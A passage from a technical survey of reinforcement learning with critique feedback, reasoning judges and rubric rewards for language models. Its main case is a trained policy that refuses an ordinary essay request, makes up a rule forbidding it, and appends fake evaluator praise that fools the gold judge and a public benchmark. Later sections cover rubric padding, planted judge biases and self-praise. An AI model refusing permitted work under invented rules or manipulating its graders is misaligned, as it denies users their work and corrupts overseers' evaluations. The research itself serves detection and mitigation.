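2. A critic, normally GPT-4o, writes a step-by-step critique of each answer. If its verdict disagrees with the rule, the trainer asks for a new critique.
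3. If all seven answers are wrong, the policy revises each one after reading its critique.
4. The verifier scores the revisions. The trainer keeps one, choosing a correct revision if there is one.
5. The trainer updates the policy on the seven answers and the revision together.

The objective is the sum of two parts:

J = J_initial + J_revised

The first part of the objective is the usual GRPO objective for the policy's own answers. The second trains the policy to produce the revision without seeing the critique, although some of the revision's tokens may be very improbable from the question alone. It multiplies each token's advantage by p / (p + 0.1), where p is the probability the policy gives that token given only the question and the preceding part of the revision. In the gradient, tokens with a probability of about 0.1 get the most weight, three times as much as tokens with a probability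 near 1. Zhang and colleagues call this policy shaping. They also dropped the KL penalty so that the policy could move further toward the revisions, and kept only one revision for every seven ordinary answers because a larger share made training unstable.

They trained on 4,000 mathematics questions and tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks and three covering science and general knowledge. Dr. GRPO in the table is a variant of GRPO without the KL penalty or the division by the standard deviation, so it is a closer comparison than plain GRPO. AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 together have only 70 problems but account for a quarter of the overall average, so the table also gives the average of the other six benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

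| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, all eight | Qwen2.5-7B, six larger | Qwen3-8B, all eight | Qwen3-8B, six larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 34.7 | 53.2 | 53.1 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 45.0 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7 | 48.0 | 64.5 | 63.3 |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" only | 44.6 | 48.1 | 66.0 | 63.3 |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" and the reference answer | 45.3 | 48.3 | 66.3 | 64.4 |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.1 | 49.0 | 68.3 | 65.0 |

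With step-by-step critiques, the method beat plain GRPO by 5.9 and 4.5 points, and Dr. GRPO by 4.4 and 3.8. On the six larger benchmarks, the lead over Dr. GRPO shrank to 1.0 and 1.7 points. More than four fifths of the advantage on Qwen2.5-7B came from the two small competitions, where the method solved about 11 more problems.

### Whether the critique matters or only the extra attempt

Zhang and colleagues gave both methods eight answers per question in the update, but the comparison is still unequal. When all seven of the critique method's initial answers fail, the policy writes seven revisions and the trainer picks the best, so the policy gets 14 attempts at its hardest questions, compared with eight under GRPO.

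The version with only the word "incorrect" is a useful control because it gets the same extra attempts, but its critique never varies. The policy revises only when every answer has failed, so the critique is the same sentence each time. This version achieved about two fifths of the full method's gain over Dr. GRPO when averaged over all eight benchmarks, but almost none of it on the six larger ones. Extra attempts alone therefore don't seem to explain the improvement, although the critique's content accounts for only about one or two points on those six benchmarks.

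In a further test that supports this, swapping "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques' conclusions made training unstable and lowered performance. Critiques of about 2,000 tokens gave a slightly lower average than critiques of about 700, so more detail didn't always help.

How the trainer uses the revision seems to matter as much as the critique. Adding a randomly chosen revision to the group raised Qwen2.5-7B's average by 0.6 points, preferring correct revisions added 0.7, and policy shaping added 3.1.

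Training took slightly more computation, rising from 240 to 245 GPU-hours for Qwen2.5-7B and from 296 to 315 for Qwen3-8B. These figures presumably exclude GPT-4o's computation, since the researchers don't run that model themselves.

GPT-4o's critiques could also have contained knowledge that the GRPO baseline never received, but a strong teacher seems unnecessary. Critiques from DeepCritic, a 7-billion-parameter model, led to a slightly higher average than GPT-4o's did, 48.0 against 47.1. Qwen3-8B reached 68.1 when it wrote its own critiques with the reference answer in view, nearly the same as with GPT-4o. It reached 66.1 without the reference answer, so giving the critic access to the answer helps.

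There is less evidence for other models and subjects. Critique-GRPO raised Llama-3.2-3B's average to 29.9, against 24.8 for plain GRPO, but the researchers report no Dr. GRPO result for this model, so dropping the KL penalty may account for some of the gain. All the training questions were in mathematics. On the three benchmarks from other fields, Critique-GRPO beat Dr. GRPO by 0.8 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 1.5 with Qwen3-8B.

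*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea by putting all of a group's failed answers and their critiques in one prompt. The policy can then combine a good first half from one attempt with a good second half from another.

### Training the critic by the revisions it produces

A reward for a critic's verdict doesn't depend on whether its advice is any use. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded the advice by its results. Their method, CTRL, trains a critic to help a fixed model, the generator, correct its programs. The critic reads a problem and a program and writes an analysis, some suggestions and a verdict. The generator then writes a revised program y. The critic's training maximises

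J = E[R(y)]

where R(y) is 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise.

Few critiques lead to a working program, so the researchers began with an easier stage. They showed the critic the test results, collected the critiques it wrote, and fine-tuned it to write the same critiques without seeing the results. They then trained it with GRPO. The critic wrote several critiques of the same program, the generator made one revision for each, and GRPO made the critiques whose revisions passed the tests more likely. Both critic and generator started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and the training set had 18,820 programming problems.

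The next table shows results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, as percentages of all problems. "Repaired" means a wrong program became right, and "broken" means a right program became wrong.

| Critic | Rounds | Solved | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 1 | 8.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| After the first stage of CTRL | 1 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
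| GPT-4o | 1 | 10.7 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| CTRL | 1 | 11.8 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 5 | 9.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 12.5 | 7.0 | 2.4 |
| CTRL | 5 | 16.2 | 9.2 | 0.9 |

In one round, the trained critic repaired about as many programs as GPT-4o but broke fewer than half as many. So its early advantage came from leaving correct programs alone, which requires judging them accurately. Over five rounds, it also repaired more.

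The abstract's "106.1% relative" improvement is the rise from 7.9 to 16.2 percent on a benchmark where the generator fails most problems. Results on other benchmarks were weaker. After one round, the share of problems solved rose from 30.5 to 33.2 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent programming problems, and from 77.8 to 78.8 percent on MBPP+, a set of basic ones. With GPT-4o as the generator, the critic raised the CodeContests score from 20.6 to 25.5 percent over five rounds. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o did better with critiques from the untrained Qwen model than from the trained critic.

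The comparison between critics is fair because each had the same number of rounds, but the comparison with no critic is not, since five rounds can produce six programs and five critiques while the baseline gets one program. Xie and colleagues also don't compare CTRL with using the same problems and tests to train the generator itself. Reinforcement learning on thousands of problems may have made their critic better at programming, so that its critiques pass on its own solutions. Xie and colleagues found that its critiques led to larger changes in the code than self-critique did, and interpreted this as a willingness to recommend major revisions, but a critic that dictated its own solution would produce the same pattern.

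Several successors reward more than the final result. *RefCritic* (2025) applies the approach to mathematics and rewards both a correct verdict and a successful revision. *Critique-RL* (2025) also trains for both, in two stages. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) points out that a revision can improve for reasons other than the critique. Its method credits the critic only if the critique identified a real weakness, the policy followed the advice, and the targeted aspect improved. It also alternates between training the critic and the policy, to keep the advice within the current policy's abilities.

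### Critiques that invent errors or give away the answer

An example in Critique-GRPO has both faults. In the problem, a sphere is inscribed in a cone, and the sphere's surface area equals the area of the cone's base. The policy used a wrong formula for the sphere's radius, then correctly worked out that the base's radius is twice the sphere's. GPT-4o objected that the formula ignored the condition about the areas, which wasn't the error. It then called the next substitution "unnecessary", though it was correct. Near the end, the critique recommended the right method and stated the correct answer, 7/25.

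The trainer's filter wouldn't catch these false objections because it checks only whether the verdict is correct, and the policy's answer was wrong. Wang, Yue and Chen inspected 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found mistakes in about 20 percent, including correct steps marked as wrong and missed errors. Their models still improved, so training can work despite some bad critiques. DeepSeek's meta-verifier is one remedy for invented errors.

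Rewarding a judge for critiques that resemble human ones can cause other problems. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a judge rewarded for covering the points in human critiques wrote far too many points. After the researchers changed the measure to penalise this, the judge eventually learned to repeat the same critique.

Giving away the answer is potentially more serious, because a reward for the final answer is the same whether the policy repaired its argument or copied the result. If the policy copies 7/25 from the critique, the verifier scores the revision 1, training favors that revision, and the update makes the policy more likely to produce 7/25 from the question alone. This would encourage what Mang and colleagues called Miracle Steps, which are unsupported leaps to a correct answer.

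Zhang and colleagues saw something close to this. When they put complete expert solutions into the critiques, the models tended to reply with a concluding sentence and the right answer instead of a derivation. But adding only the reference answer to the word "incorrect" barely changed the results, so copied answers probably don't explain most of the gain from step-by-step critiques. Because those critiques can also contain much of the correct solution, a better test would remove the answer and the corrected steps, leaving only the location of the error.

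Leaks can also come from automatic feedback. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that 60 of its training environments revealed some form of the reference to the model, most often through feedback text, tool results or error messages. In one set of programming tasks, every failed submission returned the names of the hidden tests and whether each had passed. The environments now return only correctness, scores and counts, which stops the leak but also removes most of the detail that makes feedback useful.

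Some researchers try to prevent leaks through the critic's instructions. The critic in *NLPG* (2026) must propose a reusable procedure and may not copy answers, names or dates from the task. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), the critic may give at most two high-level suggestions. These instructions are easy to add, but a critic judged on whether revisions succeed has an incentive to get round them, so developers should still search the critiques for the reference answer.

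### Self-critique without outside feedback

A model needs a separate critic only if it can't reliably find its own mistakes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen even when a model repairs a good share of its errors. Suppose it answers a fraction p of questions correctly, and that revision repairs a fraction a of the wrong answers and breaks a fraction b of the right ones. Revision helps only if

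(1 − p) × a > p × b

A model that is right 90 percent of the time and changes 5 percent of its right answers to wrong ones has to correct more than 45 percent of its wrong answers to improve its accuracy. At the same 5 percent rate, a weaker model can improve by correcting a smaller share, because it has fewer right answers to lose.

Xie and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 78 percent of the MBPP+ tasks on its first try. When it revised its solutions using its own critiques, it fixed 3.5 percent of the tasks and broke another 3.5 percent. Five rounds of critiques from GPT-4o lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's score to 74.6 percent, but raised its score on the much harder CodeContests. When GPT-4o critiqued its own CodeContests programs for five rounds, the gains and losses again cancelled out. Wang, Yue and Chen likewise found that their models did worse when they critiqued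 and revised their own answers than when they answered directly. The models missed real errors and flagged correct solutions.

Giving a critic outside information makes a large difference. When the untrained Qwen critic could see the test results, it raised the CodeContests score from 7.9 to 11.8 percent in one round and broke no correct programs. This matched the trained CTRL critic, which did not see the results.

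Self-critique may still be useful during training. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own critiques without the reference answer, Critique-GRPO brought it to an average of 66.1, against 64.5 for Dr. GRPO. Zhang and colleagues describe this version as using no external supervision. The result is compatible with the earlier findings, because the trained model answers directly and so can't revise a right answer into a wrong one. However, it covers only one model.

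*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) directly trains a model to criticise each of its own steps as it reasons. The model marked 23 percent of its steps as wrong, compared with 19 percent under automatically produced labels, and the researchers saw no sign of reward hacking. The similar percentages show that the model didn't approve every step, but they don't establish that it marked the right ones as wrong.

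*ReCrit* (2026) trains the policy to handle criticism that may be mistaken. The policy answers a scientific question, receives randomly chosen supportive, opposing or neutral feedback, and answers again. A reward for the final answer alone would give 0 both to a policy that never found the solution and to one that abandoned a correct solution under criticism. *ReCrit* scores the change from the first answer to the second, so the trainer can penalise giving in to a bad critique separately from failing to solve the problem.

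## Training on open-ended tasks with reasoning judges and rubrics

Most of the critique experiments used an answer key or tests to check whether a revision had succeeded. Essays, medical advice and explanations of a research field have no such check, so developers training a policy on these tasks have to base its reward on a judge's opinion.

In Raychev's experiments with stories, reasoning judges mostly gave worse rewards than judges that answered immediately. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at first seemed to find the opposite in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, but reading their best policy's answers changed what the result meant.

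### The set-up at Meta and Yale

Like Gao, the researchers used a gold judge both to label the training data for smaller judges and to score the finished policies. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They chose it partly because they could read its reasoning and partly because it comes from a different family than the Qwen3 models they trained as judges. It scored various models' answers to ordinary user requests on a scale from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples.

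The judges had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. Those without reasoning learned to output the gold judge's score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning along with its scores, a step called distillation. They then went through GRPO with the reward

r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where s is the gold judge's score and ŝ the trained judge's. A judge that gives 6 when the gold judge gave 8 earns 0.95, and one that gives no valid score earns −1. This second stage mainly taught the judges to finish their output properly. The share of malformed outputs fell from between 5 and 10 percent to less than 1 percent.

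The researchers then used the judges to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps with no KL penalty. Each policy wrote eight answers to each request. The reward was the judge's expected score, so a judge that put 70 percent of its probability on 8 and 30 percent on 7 gave a reward of 7.7. This separates answers that would tie if the judge gave only whole numbers. The gold judge periodically scored each policy's answers to 1,000 new requests.

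Reasoning judges made training compute-intensive. The most thorough 8-billion-parameter judge wrote an average of 982 tokens of reasoning per answer. The researchers used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge, and a full run took about 120 hours.

### What the two judges' scores showed

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most reached the maximum reward of 9 from the training judge, while the gold judge's score rose, peaked and fell, as in Gao's experiments. Larger judges delayed the fall and generally led to a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall. The researchers also tried a KL penalty at four strengths with that judge and the Llama policy, and it didn't prevent the fall either.

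With the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the training judge's score again approached the maximum, but this time the gold judge's score kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Results for the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell in between. Policies trained with it reached a higher peak than those trained with the equivalent judge without reasoning, and then declined less severely.

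The larger reasoning judges appeared to have worked, going by the scores alone. The only warning was that the scores suddenly began rising faster late in the run, which the researchers took as a sign that the policies had discovered an effective strategy.

### What the best policy was writing

The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge learned to refuse requests. When a user asked for an essay on personal habits, it replied that the platform's rules did not allow it to write one. It then made the answer appear to have ended and added an assessment, written as if by an evaluator, that praised the refusal. Finally, it made up a rule that forbade exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers manually inspected about 100 of the policy's answers and found this strategy in all of them.

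The gold judge treated the invented rule as real. In its reasoning about the essay, it stated that the request was not allowed, concluded that the refusal was correct, and found no sign of manipulation. The researchers had already instructed it in the prompt to give very low scores to answers designed to win high ones, because they had seen similar tricks in early trials. They rewrote the prompt several more times, adding rules aimed at this pattern, but the gold judge still missed it.

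The exploit also worked on a public benchmark, Arena-Hard v2. In the creative writing part, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6 percent on this part, behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4) but ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2). It scored 39.1 percent on the hard prompts, which include mathematics and software questions. The two Qwen policies did not do as well, and the researchers attribute this to differences between the starting models.

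This result matters for other studies that measure progress on Arena-Hard. The work on rationale consistency described earlier, for example, compared judges on the same creative writing test. Nothing suggests that its policies cheated, but a policy that refuses to write anything can also score high on this benchmark.

### Agreement with the gold judge and results in training

Liu and colleagues also trained several variants of their judges, so we can compare an offline test with the outcome of training. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of 738 answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance-level agreement.

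| Training judge | Agreement | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8 billion, distilled, long reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 8 billion, distilled, medium reasoning | 86.0 | In between |
| 8 billion, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4 billion, distilled, long reasoning | 85.9 | High |
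| 4 billion, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8 billion, distilled, short reasoning | 79.9 | More severe hacking than with medium reasoning |

The judge at the top of the table agreed with the gold judge most often, but the policies trained with it still visibly hacked it. It used rubrics that the gold judge had written for each request. Such rubrics raised the agreement of an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge from 41.7 to 60.9, but added only two points after the judge was trained. Three judges had an agreement of about 86, yet one's policies did well, another's did moderately and the third's did badly. A developer therefore could not have used the offline test to predict which of these three judges would work.

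Policies got higher gold scores when their judges were distilled from the gold judge's reasoning, and when that reasoning was longer. Judges trained to reason with GRPO alone, without the gold judge's reasoning, were no better as rewards than judges that didn't reason. The researchers also distilled three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge from gold-judge reasoning that averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens, and the policies' gold scores improved with each increase in length. Without any fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B was a poor reward. Its scores for the policy rose quickly, but the gold judge's scores rose little.

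A smaller experiment used judges that compare two answers. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. The reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 94.8 percent of pairs, compared with 90.0 percent for the judge without reasoning. The training results followed the same pattern as before. The Llama policy trained with the reasoning judge scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on the hard prompts, nearly level with o3 on both. Its trick this time was to add requirements the user had never stated. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own, and only the policy's answer met them. Training took about six times as long as it did when judges scored each answer separately, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size.

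### What a fooled gold judge implies

In Gao's experiment, the gold model defined what counted as a good answer, so its score was correct by definition. The gold judge here stands in for a careful reader and can make mistakes. When its score falls while the training judge's rises, something has probably gone wrong. But when both scores rise, the policy may be improving or may have found a weakness that both judges share.

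Distillation is a likely source of such a weakness. A judge that learns to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning at length probably learns its errors as well, so a policy that exploits the distilled judge has a good chance of exploiting the gold judge too. Judges trained without that reasoning have different weaknesses, so the gold judge is more likely to give low scores to the exploits they reward. This less favourable explanation fits the results at least as well as that of Liu and colleagues, who take them as a sign that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning can be critical.

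It would also explain why Raychev found the opposite. Raychev's gold judge answered without reasoning, so the reasoning judges had no reasoning to imitate, like the judges that failed in Liu's experiment. In both studies, policies got the highest gold scores when trained with the judges that most resembled the gold judge. Neither study had people rate the policies' answers, so neither shows whether this resemblance also makes the answers better.

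The experiment therefore doesn't establish that reasoning judges train better policies. Training with non-reasoning judges produced failures that the gold judge could detect, while training with reasoning judges produced at least one failure that it rewarded. A rewarded failure is worse for a developer who relies on a gold judge to decide when to stop training. The policies may have been really improving before the sudden rise, in which case an earlier checkpoint might be useful, but the published example comes from step 1,100.

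The Arena-Hard result shows that the weakness extends beyond one model, but GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so it doesn't show how far. Arena-Hard also offers Gemini 2.5 as a judge, but the researchers used only GPT-4.1 because its versions are easier to identify. They suggest using several judges or training the judge on adversarial answers, but tested neither.

### Scoring an answer against a rubric

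Instead of asking for one overall score, a developer can give the judge a rubric for each request and have it decide whether the answer meets each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual way of turning these decisions into a reward:

R = [Σ₊ wₖ gₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ| (1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers criteria with positive weights, which describe what the answer should contain, and the second covers criteria with negative weights, which describe faults.

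Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining when to see a doctor, 3 for a safe dose of a suitable medicine and 2 for advice on drinking fluids. Recommending aspirin, which is dangerous for children, has a weight of −5, so an answer that doesn't recommend it earns 5 points. An answer that covers the doctor and the dose and doesn't recommend aspirin scores (5 + 3 + 5)/15, or 0.87. If it also recommends aspirin, it scores 0.53. A blank answer scores 0.33 because it doesn't recommend aspirin.

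A person can read the rubric and see why an answer scored as it did, which is harder with a single mark out of ten. But the reward can still be wrong if the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or if the rubric omits something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to measure these two problems separately.

### Criteria the judge should not have credited

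Researchers at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. They trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, which Liu had used as the gold judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policies' answers on the same criteria, but the researchers never used the panel's scores as rewards.

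On answers from the untrained policy, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 92 percent of the criteria. The weak judge agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science, where it wrongly credited about 20 percent of all criteria.

To see how these errors affected training, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Near the end, then, the panel rejected most of the policy's apparent new gains. The pattern was the same with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

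With the strong judge, the share did not grow, staying between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science. Some of these disagreements may not be the judge's mistakes. On a separate set of answers, gpt-oss-120b matched human experts about as well as the panel members did, while GPT-4o-mini did worse.

The two runs also scored differently on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. The policy started at 0.214. With the weak judge, it reached 0.293 at step 200 but had lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level.

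Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of error, using a language model:

- In 36 percent, the answer met only part of the criterion, such as one of two required points.
- In 35 percent, the judge credited something the answer had left unsaid. It might accept a recommendation without the reason that the criterion also asked for.
- In 29 percent, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific claim.

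The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, but in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. The policies seem to have exploited a general leniency, whereas Liu's policy found a single trick. A better judge is a good remedy for this kind of exploitation, but it requires more computation for every answer in every group. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this is partly why judges that use less computation remain common.

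### Better rubric scores and worse answers

The strong judge did not solve the second problem. The panel compared the medical policy trained with that judge to the original model twice, once with the rubrics and once without them. Of the 432 questions left after excluding ties, the panel's majority preferred the trained policy on 373 (86 percent) when it had the rubrics. Without them, it preferred the original model on 355 (82 percent).

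The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90 percent of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to consult a doctor. Less than 9 percent rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults. After training, the policy satisfied 42.5 percent of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6 percent, but slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding faults than before. The largest gain, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, was in safety disclaimers, which are easy to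 add to any medical answer.

Much of the drop in factual correctness seems to come from answers getting longer. The panel was told to count false claims, so a longer answer gets a lower rating even if the share of its claims that are false stays the same. When the researchers compared answers to the same question at different points in training, those that met more of the inclusion criteria contained more false claims, but the share of false claims was no higher. A patient who reads the longer answer still sees more false claims.

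The panel also had to rate conciseness, which the rubrics hardly covered, so some disagreement between the two evaluations was likely. Still, the same judges reversed their preference when they no longer had the rubric, and most readers would probably not consider an answer nearly three times as long, with more errors, an improvement.

All four main runs showed the same preference for the original model, although quality fell less with a stronger judge. In medicine, one panel member's ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The researchers trained only once in each setting. They didn't train with a more balanced rubric, so the link between the rubrics' one-sidedness and the longer answers remains a correlation.

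### Planting a bias to see when hacking starts

An ordinary judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows in advance which one a policy will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted a known bias. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is

J_biased = J_unbiased + α × b

where J_unbiased is an ordinary rubric score from a judge, and b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The weight α was 0.5 in the main experiments. Because the trainer records the two parts separately, the researchers can see exactly how much of the reward comes from the planted bias without relying on a gold judge.

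They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following (the VerInstruct dataset) and on health questions from HealthBench, and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. The four planted features were particular words, a particular layout, phrases that wish the user well, and praise for the answer itself. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the biased reward had diverged from the ordinary one and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

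Six of the eight combinations led to hacking, at very different times. The odds ratio in the table covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and a ratio below 1 means it was less common.

| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
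| Instructions | Particular layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, the policy exploited a feature earlier when it correlated with good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training makes such features more common as answers improve, so the policy discovers the bonus sooner, while a feature that correlates with bad answers must first overcome the ordinary reward. Varying α from 0.3 to 1.0 in selected runs did not change the order.

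There were only six runs, and the odds ratio doesn't separate this explanation from a simpler one, that the policy finds a feature sooner if it already uses it often. The researchers themselves suggest that good wishes in the instruction task and the layout in the health task never led to hacking because these features were rare. They think longer runs might have changed this.

How fast a bias spread after its discovery seemed to depend on how easily the model could produce the feature. Most of the features became much more common within 100 steps, but the layout took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of the answers. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded only 66 percent of the time with the layout, compared with at least 95 percent for the other three.

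The late onset of reward hacking is the most useful finding for a developer. The self-praise exploit did the most damage, but a trial run of 300 steps would have shown no sign of it in either task. The instruction-following policy scored 33.3 percent on a separate benchmark, IFBench, after training with the ordinary reward and 23.7 percent after training with the self-praise bonus. On HealthBench, the scores were 47.4 and 36.1 percent. Both policies trained with the bonus scored below the untrained model.

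Arena-Hard scores would not have revealed the problem in the instruction task. The policy that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the policy trained without the bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge shares some of the preferences that the policy had learned to satisfy.

The planted biases are cruder than natural ones. The bonus of 0.5 is large, given that the researchers count any answer with an ordinary score above 0.5 as a success, and the policy receives it every time the second judge detects the feature. The onset steps are therefore better evidence of which biases a policy finds first than of how long a real run is safe.

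### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* offers a way to make a rubric harder to exploit with little extra compute. At each training step, the trainer ignores a randomly chosen share f of the criteria and calculates the reward from the rest, always keeping at least three. This is meant to stop a policy from relying on a stock phrase or layout, since the criterion that rewards it is often missing. The trainer has to score all answers to a question on the same criteria, because otherwise one answer could beat another just by being scored on easier ones.

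The mathematics shows what this can and can't do. Let δₖ be the difference between an answer's result on criterion k and its group's average. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and if the trainer drops each criterion independently, the answer's advantage has

mean = (1 − f) Σ wₖ δₖ

variance = f(1 − f) Σ wₖ² δₖ²

Suppose f is 0.5, and one answer leads its group by 10 points on a single criterion while another leads by 1 point on each of ten. Both have an average advantage of 5. But the first answer gets either 10 or nothing, depending on whether its criterion is kept, while the second usually gets between 3 and 7. Dropout therefore makes the advantage noisier for an answer that depends on one criterion, but it doesn't remove the incentive to produce such answers. The paper presents this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

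The experiments used Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and the same weak judge as Mahmoud's, GPT-4o-mini. The gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token. The table shows results for the largest policy on questions outside the training set, in percent or percentage points. The last two columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Task | Criteria dropped | Best gold score | Late gold score | Late gap between the two judges |
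|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| Medical | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout narrowed the gap by about 8 points in science and 2 in medicine. It also helped at smaller sizes, except that the 1.7-billion-parameter policy's gap on medical questions widened from 50.0 to 52.5 points when the trainer dropped half the criteria. The best share of criteria to drop varied with the model and the task. In the medical test, dropping 60 percent was slightly worse than dropping none.

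These gains are modest because dropout mostly slows the decline. In science, the gold score peaked at a similar level with and without dropout, then fell 16 to 18 points with it and 21.5 points without it. A developer who can regularly check the policy with a gold judge could stop near the peak and lose little by not using dropout, at least if the gold judge's scores are reliable. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't run those checks or has to keep training for other reasons. The advantage lasted when the researchers extended the largest policy's training to two full passes through the data, but they ran each condition only once.

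The method changes one line in the reward calculation and needs no extra calls to the judge. In the training domain, its reward on the full rubric stayed within about 1.5 points of the ordinary run's. A variant called Block Dropout requires grouping criteria with similar wording beforehand, then drops each group together. If three criteria reward the same thing, dropping half of all criteria at random removes all three only one time in eight, while dropping them as a group removes them half the time. Block Dropout had a higher gold score than ordinary dropout in both tasks and at every model size.

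POW3R, an alternative method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most, had a late gold score of 27.0 percent in the medical test, below the 28.2 percent of ordinary training. Its best checkpoint was about as good as ordinary training's, so the difference again came from the later decline.

Dropout cannot supply a criterion that nobody wrote. If 90 percent of a rubric's weight rewards adding material, a random half of the rubric will mostly reward it too, and the policy still has a reason to write longer answers. The direct fix is to add criteria that penalise known faults, as the RIFL method does. *Rubric Dropout* identifies the work of writing these criteria as the main drawback of this approach. The criteria also depend on a judge that can recognise the fault. Liu's gold judge kept rewarding invented rules even after the researchers had specifically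 warned it about them.

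## Detecting exploitation during a training run and responding to it

Better judges and methods like rubric dropout can delay reward hacking but don't rule it out, so a developer also has to watch for it while the policy trains. This is difficult because successful exploits and real improvements both raise the reward.

### What to log

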